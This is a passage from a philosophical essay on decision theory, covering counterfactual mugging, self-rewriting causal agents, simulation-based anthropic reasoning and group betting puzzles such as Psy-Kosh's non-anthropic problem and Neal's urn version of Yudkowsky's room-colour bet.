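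Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence against causal decision theory. They expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, but an agent following causal decision theory would stop using it for future problems and keep using it for problems that have already begun. They give the theory some credit for revealing its own flaws, but they do not accept that a theory which recommends its own replacement is a good account of rational choice.

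In functional decision theory, the alternative Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. If Omega has modelled that function accurately, both its prediction and her action depend on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the prediction and the action to calculators in different places that both add 6,288 and 1,048. If we imagine one working calculator giving a different answer, we should imagine the other giving it too. It doesn't matter which calculator does the sum first, so this reasoning puts the agent's price at $10,000 for both Monday's Omega and Wednesday's.

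As far as they know, their theory recommends itself in every fair problem. Under the theory, an agent must consider what would follow if a function gave an output that logic rules out. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and regard it as the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

A causal theorist can reply that the successor is right to treat the two Omegas differently. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves discuss the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose a causal agent can bind herself, before the prediction, to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and can also bind herself not to smoke. She accepts the first commitment because it makes the $1,000,000 more likely, and rejects the second because it wouldn't prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and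 Soares conclude that the difference between predictors and lesions matters for the decision.

A causal agent rejects a commitment to take a single box if it takes effect after the prediction, just as she rejects the smoking ban, because what she wants to influence is already settled. She sees Monday's prediction as like the lesion, which may be correlated with what she does but isn't affected by her rewriting. Yudkowsky and Soares group Monday's prediction with Wednesday's, because both come from a model of her decision and the lesion doesn't. So the two sides disagree about whether a past event can depend on her choice in the relevant way just because someone modelled that choice. Asking which theory recommends itself doesn't settle this, since son of CDT also recommends itself.

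Some causal theorists also accept the inconsistency that makes the agent want to rewrite herself. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce consider it rational. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a reason for accepting it, using a problem called Newcomb Insurance. In this problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box. After choosing her boxes, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. In one variant, she can also choose her boxes by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee.

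A causal agent who could fix both steps at once would toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If she decides one step at a time, then under the version of causal theory that the post favours, she takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, for an expected $125, even though she learns nothing relevant between the steps. The post argues that this mismatch needn't be a flaw, because someone who compares whole plans assumes control over a later choice that she doesn't control yet and should treat like another person's.

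Self-rewriting gives the agent this kind of control. A causal theorist can therefore agree that she should rewrite herself on Tuesday as an agent who pays, in order to influence Wednesday's prediction, without agreeing that refusing would be irrational if she had never rewritten herself. Carlsmith, who rejects causal decision theory for other reasons, describes a similar defence. If Omega gave people millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth making yourself believe it, but Paris would still be in France. He adds that critics could avoid such examples by considering only fair problems, or only changes that help in a wide range of circumstances. The restriction to fair problems excludes the Paris example but does not settle the disagreement about Monday's prediction.

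The causal view must also specify when a decision begins to affect a prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires Newcomb's predictor to fill the boxes before the participant has had ample time to think, because thinking done before the boxes are filled might influence the prediction. An agent could thus affect Omega's prediction by making up her mind in time, without any special ability to change her own code. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that people have in effect already decided before the prediction, even if they have never considered the problem, and that thinking about it only reveals a view they already hold. Neal rejects this because people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

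Neal also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. An agent who may be the simulation would then have a reason to rewrite herself to pay, even when Omega has examined the original before *t*. Suppose Omega has run one simulation of her, including her decision about how to rewrite herself, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If she is the simulation, rewriting herself to pay wins the original *hR* in expectation. If she is the original, it costs her (1 − *h*)*c* in expectation. If she cares about the original's money in both cases, her price rises from zero to the full *hR*/(1 − *h*).

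## Whether someone who never committed should pay

An agent who bound herself before the coin toss to hand over the $100 has to do so. Nesov's agent would have made that commitment if someone had described the game to her in time, but nobody did. Chris Leong argued in discussions on LessWrong that defenders of paying still have to explain why she should act as though she had committed.

Leong compares the mugging with Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes only the opaque box discovers that the predictor foresaw it. By acting as if she had committed, she finds that she was in effect committed all along, and she gets the million. In the mugging, the same reasoning favours refusing. If she keeps her $100, she discovers that she was never committed to paying, which is what she would hope to discover once the coin has landed tails. So even if she would have committed to paying,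 it doesn't follow that she should pay now.

### The case for refusing

The refuser accepts that if the coin had landed heads, her refusal would have cost her $10,000. She thinks this is irrelevant because the coin landed tails, so repeating it won't persuade her. Yudkowsky defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem with the slogan that rational agents should win and shouldn't care which method of reasoning they use to do it. She can use the same slogan to defend refusing, since she wins by keeping her money when Omega asks for it.

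Someone who never committed can still agree that committing would have been wise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses "committing" for what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) called binding. By binding yourself to take one box, you turn your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan instead of deciding from its own information and goals. On this account, we can infer from the wisdom of binding which automaton it would have been good to become, but not what someone should choose if she never became one and still has a decision to make.

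Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, defends two principles that help to explain how a plan and a later choice can rationally differ. One is that you should prefer A to B if you know that A is objectively better, meaning better in light of all the facts. He applies it to Newcomb's problem by imagining a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. In the mugging, the agent knows without such a friend that refusing leaves her $100 better off, because she knows that the coin landed tails and that Omega's prediction makes no difference on tails.

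His more general principle is that if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. This principle doesn't rule out committing in advance. If the question is how the coin will land, the agent prefers being a refuser given tails and a payer given heads, so neither policy is better either way the coin lands. She could rationally want to bind herself before the toss and rationally refuse after it, because by then she knows how the coin landed. Schwarz also points out that an agent may prefer a plan that she can't carry out, because she will switch when the time comes. For an agent who updates, "pay if asked" is such a plan unless she binds herself.

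Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described agents whom standard decision theory leads to disaster when they can't bind themselves, and argued that a rule which causes trouble only for such agents is not at fault. Christopher Meacham argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that we should reject this excuse. If he is right, the refuser can't defend her rule just by saying that she would have bound herself given the chance, since Nesov's agent never had that chance and her rule costs her $4,950 on average.

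The refuser can answer that this average includes a prize she can no longer win. Schwarz reasons similarly about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory, the victim should not pay, because blackmailers avoid people who refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane for someone who already faces a blackmailer and could escape ruin by paying. He would have the victim pay, whereas the refuser in the mugging keeps her money, but both base the choice on the agent's actual situation.

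An agent who isn't sure which side is right might hedge. Suppose she gives probability *e* to the view that she should follow the best policy and 1 − *e* to the view that only the actual outcome counts, and suppose she measures both views in dollars. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, paying gains (*R* − *c*)/2 on the policy view and loses *c* on the other. Her price is

*c* = *eR* / (2 − *e*)

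With a $10,000 prize, she pays Nesov's $100 if she thinks there is at least a one in fifty chance that the policy view is right. If she thinks the chance is one in two, she pays up to $3,333. Leong accepts that this might be sensible advice for someone who really met Omega, but it doesn't show which view is correct.

### Choosing how to decide

One reply to Leong is that a person who thinks about counterfactual mugging in the abstract is already choosing how to decide. She hasn't met Omega, so either result of the coin flip is still possible for her, and she has all the information she needs to see that paying is the better policy on average. If she therefore adopts a decision rule that leads her to pay, she will already be disposed to pay when Omega appears. If she reconsiders then by that rule, she will reach the same answer.

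Which decision theory an agent adopts depends on the standard she uses to choose it. An evidential agent might ask which theory will give the best results in each future situation, as judged by her beliefs in that situation. She will then choose evidential decision theory again, but this is circular, because any theory does best by its own standard. If she instead asks which theory has the best expected results by her current beliefs, she will choose an updateless one. The defender of paying thinks people should ask this second question when they do decision theory, since its purpose is to guide what they do later.

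Leong doesn't object to adopting such a policy for future muggings. He is asking about a mugging the agent already faces, and he finds the argument for paying there circular too. The argument is meant to show that she should take the heads outcome into account, but it relies on payers doing better on average, and that average already includes the heads outcome. His opponent replies that Leong's reasoning is also circular, because dismissing heads on the grounds that the agent knows it didn't happen assumes that she should update. Leong admits he has no argument from first principles for considering only the actual outcome. He treats it as most people's starting point and wants a reason strong enough to change their minds.

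The defender also doubts that we can imagine an agent with no history. An agent gets her ways of reasoning from evolution, upbringing, a designer or earlier experience, and any of these can take the place of thinking ahead. She may refuse a few muggings before she learns to pay, and we can't call those early refusals rational or irrational without knowing her prior. But she would be wrong to keep refusing forever. Leong replies that if she is mugged only once, this amounts to saying that she may refuse.

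I think the defender is right about anyone who considered the problem in advance and decided to pay, which might include most people who have read about it. But Nesov's agent made no such decision. If she asks which way of deciding is best by her present estimate, she already knows the coin landed tails, so she will choose to be someone who refuses, like the causal agent who rewrites herself too late.

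*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a different reason to pay. On its account, the intuition behind such cases comes from something outside decision theory, like cooperating with one's past self, and fitting it into a theory of rational choice only makes it look absurd. Someone who cares about cooperating with her past self then has an ordinary reason to pay. But that self never asked for anything, and her price would depend on how much she cares about what it would have wanted.

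Leong tests such loyalty by raising the stakes. Suppose Omega demands the agent's hand and would have saved her life if the coin had landed the other way. His opponent compares this to a friend who would risk great harm to save you, trusting that you would do the same. You might think it worth giving up your hand to save the friend's life, because it could have been your life at stake. But the friend exists and will die without your help, whereas the person who would have benefited in the mugging is a version of the agent who was never in danger. Leong sees no reason for an agent to help if she doesn't care about such versions of herself.

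### Building an agent who pays

Some defenders ask what decision theory they would program into an AI. A programmer who expects her AI to meet Omega would build one that pays, because she wants the best average result over both sides of the coin. Perhaps people should reason the way they would want such a machine to reason.

The programmer and the machine know different things. When she writes the program, the coin might still land heads, and she can hope for the prize. After tails, the machine can gain nothing by paying. To conclude that it should pay anyway, we have to assume that it should judge the payment by its programmer's probabilities, and Leong is asking someone to justify that assumption.

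Leong adds that Omega might have set up the game before anyone built the AI. A programmer who already knew that the coin had landed tails would build an AI that refuses to pay, even if she otherwise admired updateless reasoning. The AI's betting price therefore depends on what its programmer knew when she wrote it. The argument is even weaker for a person, because evolution and upbringing didn't shape people by estimating how much Omega would pay.

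Another version of the argument drops the designer and starts from the claim that sufficiently capable agents would rewrite themselves to behave as they would have committed to behaving. Anyone who wants to understand or imitate such agents should therefore study theories that recommend paying. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pay in future muggings, but a much weaker reason to think that someone should pay if she hasn't rewritten herself and already knows she has lost the toss.

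### A game in which payers always come out ahead

Leong eventually found an argument that satisfied him, in a symmetric version of the mugging that another contributor had thought of independently. It is called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Her result depends on what she would do in both cases:

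| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. We can therefore compare them without averaging over a coin toss that the agent already knows she lost. Yet an agent who treats as fixed what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way will refuse, since refusing saves her $100 in every case.

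The contributor who proposed the game couldn't think of a reverse case, in which people who ignore the other outcome are certain to do better. There can't be one if the result depends only on policies and the agent picks the policy that is best according to her prior. If another policy did better on both sides of the coin, it would also do better on average, so she would have picked it.

But a critic of Leong's argument can pay in this game and still refuse in the mugging. An agent who has seen the coin land heads can reason that she would have thought exactly the same way on tails. The two choices are linked decisions, which must come out the same because the agents making them reason identically. If she pays, she can expect that she would also have paid on tails and that Omega will give her the $10,000. The critic compares her to one of two identical prisoners in rooms with differently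 coloured walls, since the side of the coin should affect her reasoning no more than the wall colour affects theirs.

This agent pays to get money in the actual world, and she needn't care about the other outcome for its own sake. Let *d* be the amount by which her paying now raises the probability that she would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An evidential agent who has updated on the coin will pay up to *dR* in the symmetric game, which is the full $10,000 if the two decisions are perfectly linked. In the original mugging she will still pay nothing, because there is no prize left for her to win.

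Leong conceded that the symmetric game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the mugging. He still thought the game was a counterexample to the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what she knows, and that it therefore removed the strongest objection to paying. The critic replied that the principle overlooks a distinction between facts that don't depend on the agent's decision, such as how the coin landed, and facts that do, which might include what Omega predicted. Leong then recognised that he had also been assuming that the agent's choices on heads and tails were independent.

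To break the link, Leong suggested that Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. A payer now gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, so she still does better than a refuser either way. He hoped that an agent who saw tails would then have to compare whole policies rather than reason that her two decisions must match, since someone might consistently pay $100 and refuse to pay $200.

The difference in amounts seems too small to make the evidential agent refuse. With $10,000 at stake, she pays the $200 as long as doing so raises the probability that she would have paid $100 on heads by more than two percentage points. She would refuse only if the different amounts removed nearly all of the link between the two choices. The symmetric game is therefore a problem for causal agents, and for anyone who treats the two choices as independent, but an evidential agent can update on the coin and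 still collect her $9,900.

### A trap without Omega

In the ordinary mugging, one might also suspect that Omega is playing a trick. Scott Garrabrant's card game in *Embedded Agency* avoids this worry because Bob isn't trying to trap Alice. He loses *p*² dollars if her card is Low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is High, where *p* is the probability he gives to High, so he minimises his expected loss by reporting his true probability. They sit in separate rooms, so he can't read her face, and they play only once.

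Suppose Alice always hides a High card and shows a Low one with probability *s*. If Bob sees no card, he gives High a probability of 1/(2 − *s*). Alice always loses *p*² dollars, whichever card she has, so her average loss is

½ × 1 / (2 − *s*)

She loses 25 cents on average if she never shows a Low card, 33 cents if she shows half of them and 50 cents if she shows them all. Even showing Low cards occasionally costs her money, because a hidden card is then less likely to be Low.

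Bob's probabilities *p* are accurate, so they average one half over both cards. The average of *p*² is therefore ¼ plus the variance of *p*, and Alice's average loss is 25 cents plus that variance. Anything Bob learns about her card, including what he learns from her silence, makes his estimate vary more and so costs her money.

Garrabrant argues that Alice creates the mugging herself by wanting to be able to keep secrets. Governments and companies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny a claim even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal won't give them away when they do have something to hide. The card game explains why someone with no important secret might do the same.

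Garrabrant's card game does not close Leong's gap. Once Alice has seen that her card is Low, hiding it still costs her 25 cents, and the benefit would have come only if her card had been High. In ordinary life people keep secrets repeatedly, and a reputation for silence benefits them later, so even a causal agent can see a reason to keep them. Garrabrant's rules exclude such a reputation, and I suspect the game appeals to us partly because we forget this.

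### The agent might be the simulation

In all the arguments so far, the agent can be certain that the coin landed tails. She may lose that certainty if Omega predicts her choice by simulating her. *Counterfactual Mugging* does not specify how Omega computes what she would have done. Suppose that on heads, Omega runs one simulation in which it tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. On tails, it runs no simulation and asks the real person.

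Suppose the agent who hears the request thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and that if she is the simulation, she cares about the real person's money as if it were her own. Paying has different causal effects in the two cases:

- If she is the simulation, the coin landed heads and her payment causes Omega to give the real person *R*. Nobody loses real money.
- If she is the real person, the coin landed tails and she loses *c*.

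A causal agent therefore values paying at ½*R* − ½*c* and refusing at zero. She will pay up to *R*, which is $10,000 in Nesov's case and the same limit she would have committed to before a fair toss. If she gives probability *s* to being the simulation, the most she will pay is *sR*/(1 − *s*), so she will pay the $100 even if *s* is only 1%.

This price depends on the simulated agent caring about the real person. If she values the real person's money at a tenth of her own, the price with even odds falls to $1,000. If she cares only about what happens inside the simulation, she has no reason to pay, and neither does the real person. Omega's honesty also matters, because the real Omega never lies, but in the simulation it says the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If the agent trusts anything Omega might say, even in a simulation, she can rule out being in one.

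The right credence isn't always obvious either. Suppose Omega also simulates her on tails, although that simulation doesn't affect what she gets. She might now be the simulation on heads, the simulation on tails or the real person on tails. If she gives each a probability of one third, she would still pay up to $10,000. But because the coin is fair, she might instead give the heads case one half and each tails case one quarter. She would then pay up to $20,000, because she thinks she is twice as likely to be the simulation on heads as the real person on tails. If Omega demanded $15,000, she would pay, and that policy loses $2,500 on average.

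*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, investigates which beliefs of this kind lead causal agents to the policy that was best beforehand, as judged by evidential reasoning that conditions on the agent's policy. The paper uses generalised thirding, which makes the agent's credence in being in a situation proportional to the expected number of agents in it. In the example above, the expected number is one half in each of the three situations, so the agent's credence in each is one third.

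The paper's model covers predictors, twins and anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, which may be random. For each of them, a dependence function gives the probability of each response under every policy the agent might have. If the response can be reproduced by sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times and reacting to the samples, we can treat each sample as a simulation and let the agent wonder whether she is in one.

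The paper proves that, under this condition, a causal agent can accept a policy exactly when the expected utility calculated beforehand has a zero or negative slope from that policy towards each action. The policy that was best beforehand always passes this test, but a worse one can too, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a curve. A model with simulations is possible exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients.

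Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition. A perfect Omega needs only one sample. An Omega that is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, can simulate the agent with probability 2*q* − 1 and otherwise guess at random. The expected number of simulated agents on heads is then *h*(2*q* − 1), and the expected number of real agents facing the request is 1 − *h*. The causal agent's price is therefore *h*(2*q* − 1)*R*/(1 − *h*), the same as the price under an earlier commitment.

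In other problems, the best policy may be only one of several that a causal agent could accept. The paper describes a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who has to cooperate twice and is more indecisive than the agent. The best policy, judged beforehand, is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. A causal agent who thinks she might be in one of her twin's simulations could settle on that policy, but also on always defecting or on cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy. The mugging doesn't have this problem because expected utility rises or falls steadily with the probability of paying.

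The paper extends the result to any differentiable dependence function by assigning these beliefs in a more general way. For functions that are continuous but not differentiable, it uses a series of simulation models that approximate the real problem increasingly closely. When the dependence is discontinuous, a tiny change in policy can suddenly change the prediction, and in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead a causal agent to the best policy. The results also require different agents' actions to be independent of one another once their policies are fixed.

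Omega might predict people without simulating them, perhaps by recognising a few traits that payers share. The paper suggests that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, if it is certain to match what she does. That would give her a reason to pay even if Omega runs no simulation, but she would have to believe that she might be something in Omega's mind that may have no experiences. If she has good reason to think she might be a simulation, the argument works without answering Leong. Paying might then help a real person who won the toss, so she no longer has to pay for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't happen.

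### Who gains from following the policy

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, by Abram Demski, separates two kinds of benefit. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent who follows the policy she would have chosen earlier does better in the situation she is actually in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If she uses this knowledge, she will take both boxes whatever the prediction was, and a predictor who understands this leaves the opaque box empty. She gets the million if she ignores the knowledge and takes only the opaque box.

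Demski calls counterfactual mugging a mixed-upside case, because the gains go to possible selves the agent no longer believes in. Garrabrant's card game is also mixed-upside, since a player with a Low card pays for the benefit she would have had with a High one. Leong's question is hard only in these mixed cases. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is all-upside, which may explain why it seems much more convincing.

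Whether an agent gains from a policy that wins on one coin result and loses on the other also depends on her prior. Suppose Omega demands $200, and one agent's prior probability of heads was 50% while another's was 1%. Paying was a good policy by the first agent's prior, but by the second's it was worth paying at most $101. Once the coin has landed tails, nothing in either agent's situation shows that the other is wrong. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, both would pay, because the payer gets $9,900 whatever her prior.

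One commenter thought that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. The cases differ, on this view, because the agent's choice in Agent Simulates Predictor can mean that the situation she seems to be in never arises, whereas Omega's victim exists whether she pays or not. Demski agreed, and added that an all-upside policy replaces some possibilities with definitely better ones, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble. Another commenter objected that reflective consistency requires both kinds of policy, since an agent who expects a mugging tomorrow would rewrite herself today to pay. Demski replied that this becomes much less clear when a mathematical fact takes the place of the coin, because nobody knows how much of her mathematical knowledge the agent should ignore. He suspected that all-upside cases could have a more objective solution and that mixed ones would need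 compromises.

*SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless decision theory, contains a mixed-upside case with far higher stakes. We reverse its coin so that heads is still the winning side. The coin has a 999 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, but it lands tails. Omega now lets the agent choose whether it will create a Friendly AI, a superintelligent machine that brings about a very good future, or destroy the world. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have created the Friendly AI only if it had predicted that she would choose destruction on tails. If it had predicted that she would choose the Friendly AI, it would have destroyed the world.

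Before the toss, a policy of choosing destruction has a 99.9% chance of leading to the good future, compared with 0.1% for a policy of choosing the Friendly AI. Under the simplified theory, the agent should therefore destroy the world. In our price formula, *R* is the difference in value between the good future and destruction, and *h* is 0.999. She should be willing to give up 999*R*, and Omega asks for only *R*.

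The post defends this verdict by treating the agent as a computation. On heads, no conscious version of her faces the request, but the same computation still determines what Omega predicts and so whether the world survives. So in a sense her decision also matters on heads, where no one experiences making it. But a refuser can accept all of this and still object that the coin landed tails.

A commenter objected that the verdict depends on what the agent values. An agent who cares how the future goes in her own world, and is indifferent to what happens in other worlds, will choose the Friendly AI. The post's author agreed that the simplified theory would recommend this to her, because it takes her values as given. But even an agent with entirely unselfish values would save the world if she updated on the coin, so the dispute over whether to update or follow the policy can't simply be about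 selfishness.

Leong accepted that wanting to have committed counts in favour of paying, but doubted that it was enough to make someone submit to torture. If the policy argument is correct, the size of the loss makes no difference, since the payoffs already include it. An agent who hedges between the two views can treat the cases differently. With Nesov's figures, she pays if she gives the policy view a probability of at least about 2%, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. In the Friendly AI case, she would lose as much by destroying the actual world as she could gain in the other one, so she would destroy it only if she thought the policy view slightly more likely than not.

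## Group bets in which everyone exists before the coin is tossed

The agent in a counterfactual mugging decides alone, knowing how the coin landed. We can also use the commitment question to set a price when several people who reason alike have to decide at the same time, without knowing the result. In the bets below, they are all alive before the toss and can agree on a policy, so nobody has to imagine an earlier self. They also want the same thing, but a member who updates on what she learns may still want to break the agreement. Tails is the better result in these bets.

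### One decider or nine

The standard example comes from Psy-Kosh, a contributor to LessWrong, and appears in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks one of them at random as the decider, and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay":

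- If every decider says yea, the organiser donates $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails.
- If every decider says nay, he donates $700 either way.
- If the deciders disagree, he donates nothing.

Before the toss, a policy of saying yea is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. Saying nay brings in $700 for certain, so the group agrees on nay.

One of them now learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was one in ten on heads and nine in ten on tails, so by Bayes' rule her probability of tails rises to 90%. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, so she switches to yea. The other deciders reason the same way, so the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

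We can treat the $700 as a price, because it is what the group gives up in order to gamble. The most they would have committed to giving up is $550, but a decider who has updated would give up as much as $910. If the organiser offers a fixed sum between those two figures, the deciders break their agreement. (These deciders care only about the charity. If each kept a payout of her own, yea would be worth $455 in advance and nay $350, as a discussion under Stuart_Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011) works out.)

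The post asks anyone who answers that updateless decision theory or reflective consistency favours nay to also find the error in the calculation that led to $910.

### What the $910 measures

The 90% figure is correct, and the error lies elsewhere. Twenty games would cover every possible selection once: ten on heads, with each person in turn as the only decider, and ten on tails, with each person in turn left out. These games contain 10 deciders on heads and 90 on tails, so a decider who guesses tails is right nine times in ten.

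Suppose each decider writes down how much more the charity gets from yea than from nay. On heads she writes −$600 and on tails +$300. The hundred entries add up to $21,000, or $210 per decider, which is the difference between $910 and $700. But nine deciders write down each tails donation, and the charity receives it only once. Over the twenty games the charity gains $3,000 on tails and loses $6,000 on heads, so saying yea costs it an average of $150 a game.

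One commenter imagined an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random and then chooses for the group. If she finds a decider, she should choose yea, which has an expected value of $910. Otherwise she should choose nay, which pays $700. Her plan is worth $805 on average, more than either policy the deciders could agree on. So $910 is a correct price for one person who acts on this evidence alone.

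The outsider profits because she sometimes finds a non-decider and chooses nay. If a host who knew the selection always led her to a decider, she would learn nothing about the coin from meeting one, and she should always choose nay. The group is in much the same position, because the people it hears from are always deciders.

A non-decider thinks heads is 90% likely, so she expects only $190 from a group that says yea. She wants the same thing as the deciders and has reasoned just as well, but she hopes they will keep to the agreement. Each person has an even chance of being a decider, so the average of the deciders' $910 and the non-deciders' $190 is the $550 they all calculated at the start.

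### Counting the second buyer twice

A simpler bet shows more clearly where the extra money comes from. A thousand total utilitarians, who value the sum of everyone's welfare, wait in separate rooms. A seller tosses a fair coin and offers a ticket to one of them on heads or to two on tails. Each ticket costs *x* and pays $1 on tails. Their decisions are linked, so on tails the two either both buy or both refuse.

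Before the toss, they would commit to buying as long as the expected total gain was positive. Their maximum price solves

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 0

which gives *x* = 2/3, or about 67 cents.

Someone who receives the offer updates her probability of tails to 2/3, since the seller makes twice as many offers on tails. She then reasons that on tails the other person will buy as well, so she doubles the gain:

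⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) = 0

Her price is now 80 cents because she has counted the second buyer twice, first in raising the probability she assigns to tails and then in raising the gain on tails. She therefore buys at 75 cents. The group loses 75 cents on heads and gains 50 cents on tails, for an average loss of 12.5 cents.

The price depends on which of the two steps she takes:

| | Counts both linked buyers | Counts only her own ticket |
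|---|---|---|
| Keeps even odds | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Updates to 2/3 for tails | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The agents can therefore get back to the price they would have committed to in two ways. An updateless agent keeps the even odds and counts both buyers. A causal agent can update, because she counts only her own ticket, knowing that her purchase doesn't cause the other one. An agent who neither updates nor counts both buyers sets her price too low. She refuses to buy at 60 cents, although the policy of buying at that price would have earned the group an average of 10 cents.

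In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) finds the same pattern in problems where an agent is uncertain which of several copies she is. In these problems, an evidential agent who doesn't make the update generally bets the same way as a causal agent who does. We therefore can't tell from someone's bets alone which probabilities she is using.

The second buyer can also be counted twice when the update looks harmless. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) gives an example about a person who is woken more than once and forgets each waking. We can retell it with two people. A three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge with equal probability. On heads only Ann chooses between left and right, on tails only Bea does, and on edge both do. Left earns the pair $3 on heads or tails and nothing on edge. Right earns the pair $2 for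 each person who chooses it on edge, and nothing on heads or tails.

Always choosing left is worth $2 in advance, and always choosing right is worth $1.33. When Ann has to choose, she rules out tails and gives heads and edge one half each. Left is then worth $1.50. If she assumes that Bea will match her, right is worth ½ × $4 = $2, so she picks right, the worse policy. Ruling out tails doubled the odds of edge against the results in which only one person chooses. If she counts only her own $2, right is worth $1 and she correctly picks left.

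### When the choices depend on one another

Conitzer proves that updating and then choosing causally gives the best advance plan in what he calls additive games. In these games each choice contributes separately to the total, and no choice affects what anyone learns later. His agents update by the generalised thirding described earlier, as the ticket buyer did. The ticket bet is additive for a total utilitarian, because each ticket wins or loses the same amount whatever the other person does.

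Psy-Kosh's game isn't additive, since one nay on tails can make eight yeas worthless. Conitzer uses another non-additive game to show that a group can fail even when nobody has any doubt about the probabilities. Someone is woken three times, presses left or right each time, and then forgets the waking. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on the other two wakings. Pressing right on this one then gains her $100, whether the other two presses are left or right. She therefore presses right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing left.

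A causal decider in Psy-Kosh's game must likewise guess what the others will do. If she expects them to keep to the agreement and say nay, then nay is worth $700 and yea only $10, because yea would raise money only if she were the sole decider. If she expects them all to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay only $70. She goes along with the group in both cases, so the agreement to say nay holds as long as everyone trusts it, as would an agreement to say yea.

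Some commenters on Psy-Kosh's problem preferred to divide the responsibility. If nine people bring about a donation together, each takes credit for one ninth of it:

Yea: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

Nay: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

Nay is better again. The two answers would be equal if the $700 were $550, the same price as before the toss. The division cancels the update, because having nine deciders makes tails nine times as likely relative to heads, and each of them then claims a ninth of the result. One commenter suggested imagining that the organiser hands each decider an equal part of the donation to pass on.

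It is harder to say why a decider should think of her responsibility this way. When the other eight say yea, her nay costs the charity the whole $1,000. Dividing responsibility makes the members' shares sum to the group's total, but it doesn't describe what her own choice causes. The main justification for it seems to be that it gives the price the group would have agreed on.

An evidential agent can also refuse both repairs, on the grounds that $910 is the expected donation given that she is a decider and that the deciders all say yea. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends a combination of this kind, in which an agent updates on her own place in the world and then chooses evidentially. Critics object that this double counts and that it exposes the agent to diachronic Dutch books, which are sets of bets offered at different times that she accepts one by one although together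 they guarantee a loss.

For this agent the problem has the same structure as the mugging. By her present estimate, keeping to the agreement costs the charity $210, and the benefit falls in cases where she isn't a decider, which she has ruled out. Leong's question about why she should care therefore also applies here. But her position is more awkward than that of someone who refuses to pay in the mugging and at least keeps her own $100. The evidential decider wants only to help the charity, and the non-deciders, who want the same thing, expect her to harm it.

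### Green balls and red balls

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty with 20 copies of one person. An unknown binary digit of pi determines whether 18 wake in green rooms and two in red, or the other way round. Those in green rooms can accept a bet for the whole group. Yudkowsky argued that an agent who updates on the colour of her room would rewrite herself to stop doing so.

Radford Neal thinks the copies are a distraction. Neal's *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023) replaces them with twenty ordinary people. An experimenter chooses at random between an urn with 18 green balls and 2 red ones and an urn with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a ball and keeps it hidden. If everyone with a green ball accepts the bet, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one, and splits the net gain or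 loss equally. If anyone with a green ball refuses, the group wins and loses nothing.

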